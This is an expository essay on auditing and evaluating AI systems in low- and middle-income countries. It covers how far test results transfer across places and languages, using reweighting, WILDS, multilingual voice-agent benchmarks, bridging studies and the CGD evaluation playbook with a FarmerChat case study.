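"Patterns" is a somewhat strong word for these, since the fullest evidence comes from one audit that outsiders can't check. Eticas's published audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, gives partial support. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its high-risk predictions were right 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% for women. A single national score, or even one per hospital, would not have shown the difference.

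### Fewer than twenty outside audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outsiders over the past decade in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

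The total depends on what counts as one assessment. A Chilean university group has published summaries of its work on more than a dozen public systems, and counting each system separately would take the total past twenty. The count also excludes unpublished work, including two of Eticas's three full audits. Even so, outsiders have examined very few of the systems in use.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the cause is a lack of funding rather than capacity. They say that people will learn to audit once somebody pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in these regions makes its funding conditional on independent evaluation. They cite their own record, in which small teams on modest budgets completed every project that a development bank or agency paid for. These projects included thirteen shorter assessments of systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, such as a landslide warning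 model in Rwanda.

Dias, who drew on interviews with 20 practitioners, places more emphasis on shortages of skills, time and infrastructure. Auditors need people who understand machine learning, statistics, local law and the field where the system operates, and many people with these skills leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Computing is also expensive. One large evaluation of 30 language models cost $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

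Funding would cover the computing and some of the training, so the two explanations overlap. Dias also lists weak demand among the obstacles, and one of her interviewees said that the Global South companies that pay for such work mostly have foreign clients and rules to satisfy. Her budget figures also fit the funding explanation. India initially allocated about $2 million to AI trust and safety, compared with $65 million for the United Kingdom's safety institute. India's national AI mission has about $1.25 billion, so the country had money for AI but spent very little of it on trust and safety.

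But Eticas's record is weaker evidence than it appears. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that their projects are cheap because several hundred earlier audits and assessments taught them where to look. Their record shows what funding can achieve when an experienced auditor is available to hire, but not that funding would soon produce such auditors in Laos. Eticas also sells audits, so it has an interest in concluding that funders should require more of them.

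Some audits fail for reasons that neither explanation covers well. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it. The child-welfare audit had funding, skilled auditors and the data, but the public never saw the results. Funders could fix part of this problem by requiring access for auditors and publication of results before they pay for a system, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend. If several funders did so, the number of local auditors a few years later would test the funding explanation much better than anything available now.

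## When results from one place hold in another

No number of auditors could test every system in every place where people use it. Most claims about an untested place will rely on results from somewhere else, a practice called transfer. To justify it, an evaluator needs a reason to think the two places are alike in whatever affects the result.

### Reweighting by the mix of questions

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions for transfer in a series of papers beginning in 2011. In their method, the evaluator draws a diagram of what causes the result and marks everything that might differ between the tested place and the new one. She can then work out whether adjusting the existing data is enough or she needs new data.

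In the simplest case, the two places differ only in how often people ask each type of question. If the chatbot's accuracy on each type is the same in both places, the evaluator can combine the old accuracies with the new mix:

S = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the accuracy on the first type of question in the tested place, and q₁ is that type's share of the questions in the new place. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting countries, except that each weight applies to a type of question.

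Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of general health questions correctly and 60% of questions about tuberculosis. In the tested country, 2% of questions are about tuberculosis, so the overall score is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 60 = 89.4%. In a new country where the share is 20%, the score should be 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 60 = 84%. The evaluator can predict this drop without testing the chatbot in the new country if she knows what people ask about there, perhaps from telephone helpline records.

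Now suppose that pharmacies in the new country sell tuberculosis drugs under local names that the chatbot doesn't recognise, and that its accuracy on tuberculosis there is only 40%.

| | Share of tuberculosis questions | Accuracy on them | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested country | 2% | 60% | 89.4% |
| New country, predicted by reweighting | 20% | 60% (assumed) | 84% |
| New country, true figures | 20% | 40% | 80% |

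Reweighting alone would miss this, because it uses the 60% accuracy measured in the tested country. The four-point error in the overall score also understates the problem for tuberculosis patients, who get wrong answers to 60% of their questions instead of 40%.

Dividing the questions more finely can help. Suppose half the tuberculosis questions name a drug and the other half ask about symptoms. In the new country, the chatbot gets 20% of the drug questions right but still gets 60% of the symptom questions right. An evaluator who had separated the two kinds could reuse the old result for the symptom questions and collect local data only for the drug questions. But she would have to suspect in advance that drug names might cause errors, and a pharmacist in the new country is more likely to suspect this than she is.

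The formula can also rely heavily on questions that were rare in the original test. A 500-question test in the tested country would include only about ten on tuberculosis, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Reweighting makes that uncertain figure count ten times as much, which raises the overall score's margin of error from about 2.7 points to 6.4. If the original test had no tuberculosis questions, as could easily happen with a translated American test, the formula can't produce a score.

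### Evidence that transfer fails

Researchers have many examples of failed transfer but no general failure rate. The best-known collection is WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021 to test models on data from new places, times and institutions. They chose tasks in which the change of setting lowered performance, so WILDS can show how transfer fails but can't be used to estimate how often. They also described other tasks in which the change didn't lower performance.

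One WILDS task is to predict the wealth of places in 23 African countries from satellite images, with whole countries held out of training. The correlation between predicted wealth and wealth measured in surveys was 0.82 in countries the model had trained on and 0.78 in unseen ones. This small drop understates the loss, because a model can get much of that correlation by telling towns from villages. When Koh and colleagues looked at urban and rural areas separately and took the worse result, the correlation was 0.57 in the training countries and 0.45 in unseen ones. The model would therefore be less useful in a new country to an aid agency that wanted to know which of two villages was poorer.

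Another task is to identify what a building or piece of land is used for. On images from the years covered by the training data, accuracy was nearly 60% and differed little between regions. On images from 2016 onwards, it fell to 53% on average and 32% in Africa, the worst region. Testing every region on the earlier images would not have revealed this drop, so a result for a region can also stop holding over time.

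Later models did much better but did not close the gap between the worst region and the average. By 2022, researchers using CLIP, a much larger image model from OpenAI, had reached about 70% on average and 48% in the worst region. Both figures had risen by roughly 16 points.

A system can fail just from being moved to another hospital in the same country. In a third WILDS task, a model learned to recognise cancer in tissue slides from three Dutch hospitals. It was right about 93% of the time on unseen patches of those slides, and 70% of the time on different-looking slides from another Dutch hospital. Both the slides and the hospital were new to the model, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. Later methods raised the 70% to above 90%, so better training can sometimes remove the problem.

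Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined a commercial model already in use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at nine hospitals in one US network. Its performance varied between hospitals, and at the hospital where it did worst, its predictions were little better than chance. It also tended to do worse where sepsis was more common, which is where doctors would have most use for it.

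Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) write in *One Patient, Many Contexts* that medical models trained in one hospital, region or population often do worse elsewhere. They hope for models that can adapt to a new setting without retraining. Such a model might use a local list of medicines to identify an unfamiliar name as a tuberculosis drug. This is a proposal for developers, and an evaluator would still have to test whether the model adapted correctly.

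### Voice agents outside English

More recent evidence comes from voice agents, which handle spoken requests such as customer-service calls. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, December 2, 2026) extends a test that had mainly covered English. The main figures here come from *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an automated summary that the French site Le Fil IA published without human review. Six systems attempted 213 business scenarios in nine languages. Compared with English, they scored on average 17 points lower on accuracy and 11 points lower on conversation quality. The accuracy gap was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

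The developers adapted the scenarios to each language but kept the tasks and business rules the same, so reweighting by type of task would have predicted no drop. Cartesia Managed Agents completed 86% of scenarios in English and 32% in Japanese, and ElevenAgents fell from 79% to 26%. A version of Google's Gemini did better than both in Japanese, at 50%. A company in Tokyo that chose a system by its English score could easily have picked one that does poorly in Japanese.

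Le Fil IA also reports that Cartesia's system passed only 7% of the scenarios in all nine languages, and that no system passed more than 12%. Figures this low can occur even when a system passes most scenarios in each language. A system that completed 75% of scenarios in each language would pass about 7.5% of them in all nine (0.75⁹) if its failures in one language were unrelated to its failures in the others. The all-language figure matters to a company that wants to offer the same service everywhere, but a caller normally needs the system to work in only one language.

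*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) found smaller gaps in a similar test of five voice systems over 4,500 calls. Task completion in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The causes also differed. Systems failed to respond more often in Korean and interrupted more often in Mandarin, so a fix for one language might do little for the other.

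The Hindi result doesn't justify a claim about India. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language model inside a voice agent, found that one model did more than 20 points worse in Tamil than in English, and a second model did 30 points worse in Marathi, which is related to Hindi and uses the same script. The models and test differ from those of Ray and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to test Marathi separately.

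Even tests in the local language can overstate how well results transfer. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested AI agents in five Southeast Asian languages. In some tests only the conversation was in the local language, and in others the tools and background information were too. Performance generally fell as more of the task was in the local language, and the models' ranking changed. An agent that chats well with a customer in Thai may therefore still fail when the booking system and the company's rules are also in Thai.

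### Bridging studies and small local samples

Drug regulators have a cheaper alternative to repeating every trial in every country. Under the ICH's E17 guideline, companies can pool regions in trials that cover several regions from the start. The older E5 guideline, from 1998, applies when a company has tested a drug in one region and wants to sell it in another.

Under E5, the regulator and the company first consider whether the drug's effect is likely to depend on things that differ between the regions, such as genes, diet or medical practice. If not, the regulator may accept the foreign trials as they are. Otherwise, it can ask for a bridging study, a smaller study that measures how patients in the new region respond, often at several doses. If they respond much as the original patients did, the foreign results can count as evidence in the new region. If they need a lower dose to get the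 same response, the company may be able to change the dose without repeating the large trials.

An AI evaluator could use a small local sample in the same way, but she has to choose it to test the doubtful assumption. Suppose she can test the system on only 100 questions from the country with the unfamiliar drug names.

| How she divides 100 questions | What reweighting predicts | What she will typically find | Could chance explain it? |
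|---|---|---|---|
| Local mix, overall score | 84 right | 80 right | Easily |
| Local mix, the 20 on tuberculosis | 12 right | 8 right | Possibly (about a 6% chance of 8 or fewer) |
| All 100 on tuberculosis | 60 right | 40 right | Hardly (less than 1 in 10,000) |

Asking only about tuberculosis would almost certainly expose the error, and putting the new 40% into the formula would give the correct score of 80%. But this sample can't reveal a problem with general health questions, where she would still be relying on the 90% from the tested country. If she doesn't know which assumption is weak, a mixed sample is safer, though it will find only large differences.

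A small sample also can't rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. If a doctor checks 100 answers and finds none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3%, because a chatbot with that rate would give 100 answers with no dangerous ones about 5% of the time.

Bridging results from one place to another works best when researchers know which factors affect the results, and AI evaluators often don't know this. The Japanese results for voice agents show that keeping the task the same isn't enough for results to carry over.

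### Holding out whole countries

If an evaluator has already tested in several countries, she needs no new data to check her method for predicting one country's results from those of others. She sets one country aside, predicts its score from the rest, and compares the prediction with the real score. She then repeats this for each of the other countries.

Suppose she does this with ten countries, and the predictions are within 5 points for nine of them and 14 points off for the tenth. If an eleventh country is effectively another random draw from the same group, there is about a 1 in 11 chance that its prediction will be more than 14 points off.

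The calculation fails when the new country is unlike the tested ones. Results from ten countries with fast internet and plenty of online text in their languages are a poor guide to Laos, even if results from some of the ten predict results in the others well. Holding out countries can therefore show how well results transfer within a group, but it can't show that a new country belongs to that group.

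If the evaluator trains the model herself, she also has to keep the held-out country's data out of training, as Koh and colleagues did for the wealth predictions. With a commercial chatbot, she usually can't tell what the developer trained it on, so the check covers only her method of predicting scores, not how the chatbot would handle a country absent from its training data.

### Staged release with monitoring

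A developer can also release a system in a new place gradually. For example, it could start a health chatbot in five clinics, have nurses check a random sample of answers, and add clinics only while the error rate stays below a limit set beforehand. The sample would contain real questions from local patients, including some no test writer had thought of.

Checking by nurses matters because patients often can't recognise a bad answer. Li and colleagues call outputs "contextual errors" when they look reasonable but overlook something about the patient or the setting. A patient given wrong advice about a tuberculosis drug may thank the chatbot and leave, so counting complaints would miss the error.

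Monitoring figures are also easy to misread. The crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires for automated vehicles, like California's disengagement reports, can't be used to tell which company's vehicles are safer. Lin and colleagues point out that companies differ in how much they know about crashes, and that several reports can describe the same crash. Reports from two countries would be similarly hard to compare if clinics in one logged every doubtful answer and clinics in the other logged only those that led to harm.

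With random checks and a count of all conversations, staged release can show how often the system makes mistakes for the people who use it in those clinics, but not how it would do for people who gave up on it or live far from a clinic. It can also miss rare mistakes. If nurses find no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. If the chatbot turns out to be dangerous, the first patients will have borne the risk, so a developer should use the other checks first.

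### From correct answers to better lives

Results are even harder to apply elsewhere when they concern a chatbot's effect on people's lives rather than its answers. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written for low- and middle-income countries with the help of 30 experts, divides evaluation into four levels and proposes a minimum for each.

| Level | Question | Main parts of the minimum evaluation |
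|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30 to 50 varied test items, expert review, a safety measure and pass marks |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Records of first and repeated use, with experiments on improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | A measure of behaviour, a short survey and an early sign of harm |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as health or income? | A comparison with people who don't have it, using a fixed version |

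The levels build on one another. *About this playbook* explains that people are unlikely to keep using a system that performs badly, and that outcomes are unlikely to improve if they stop using it. Results can also fail to transfer at any level. A farming chatbot could give equally good answers in two countries, but farmers in one might be unable to afford the data charges, or might not trust it.

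The minimum for level 1 is cheap enough for a small charity to repeat in every country. If a chatbot gets 80% of 40 questions right, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and if a fifth of the questions are about tuberculosis, only eight questions cover it. A set this small is enough to show that a chatbot is plainly unfit for a country, but not that it is as accurate there as elsewhere.

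Level 4 is the most expensive, so the playbook suggests that teams consider combining measures from levels 2 and 3 into a "surrogate index" that predicts long-term outcomes. A team could in principle build this index from a trial in one country and use it in another. The team would be assuming that the link between using the chatbot and, say, earning more is the same in both countries, much like assuming that accuracy on tuberculosis is the same. If farmers in the second country can't buy the recommended fertiliser, they may use the chatbot just as often and earn nothing extra.

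According to the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, organisations using the playbook wanted to see how their peers applied it, and the Center published case studies in December 2026. The Center's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* goes through all four levels for FarmerChat, which advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries on crops and livestock. One of its two authors runs Digital Green, the organisation behind FarmerChat, so the assessment isn't independent, though it is fairly open about what remains unknown.

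At level 1, further training raised the system's average recall, roughly the share of the correct information that its answers included, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one test of crop advice. Recall improved much less for some crops than for others, so the gain might not carry over to a country that grows different crops, even if the language and the farmers' questions were similar.

At level 2, removing a long registration process raised completed sign-ups by 21%. When a partnership with one telephone company let farmers use FarmerChat without data charges, they asked 31% more questions. The size of that effect probably depends on data prices and farmers' incomes, so Digital Green would have to measure it again elsewhere. Longer sessions were harder to interpret, because farmers who spent more time in the app might have been interested or confused.

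Level 3 shows how a result from one country can be taken to describe a whole product. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on FarmerChat's advice. The figure describes what Kenyan users reported, and can't establish what farmers did in the other five countries. Women make up 35% of users, and interviews suggest that low trust keeps other women away, so even within a country, current users' experience may not hold for women who haven't joined.

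Digital Green is now running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux to test whether FarmerChat improves farmers' lives. A good trial can establish whether one version of the app helped the farmers who took part. The Center for Global Development expects that good results could lead Digital Green to expand into new countries, where it would have to adapt the app again at several levels.
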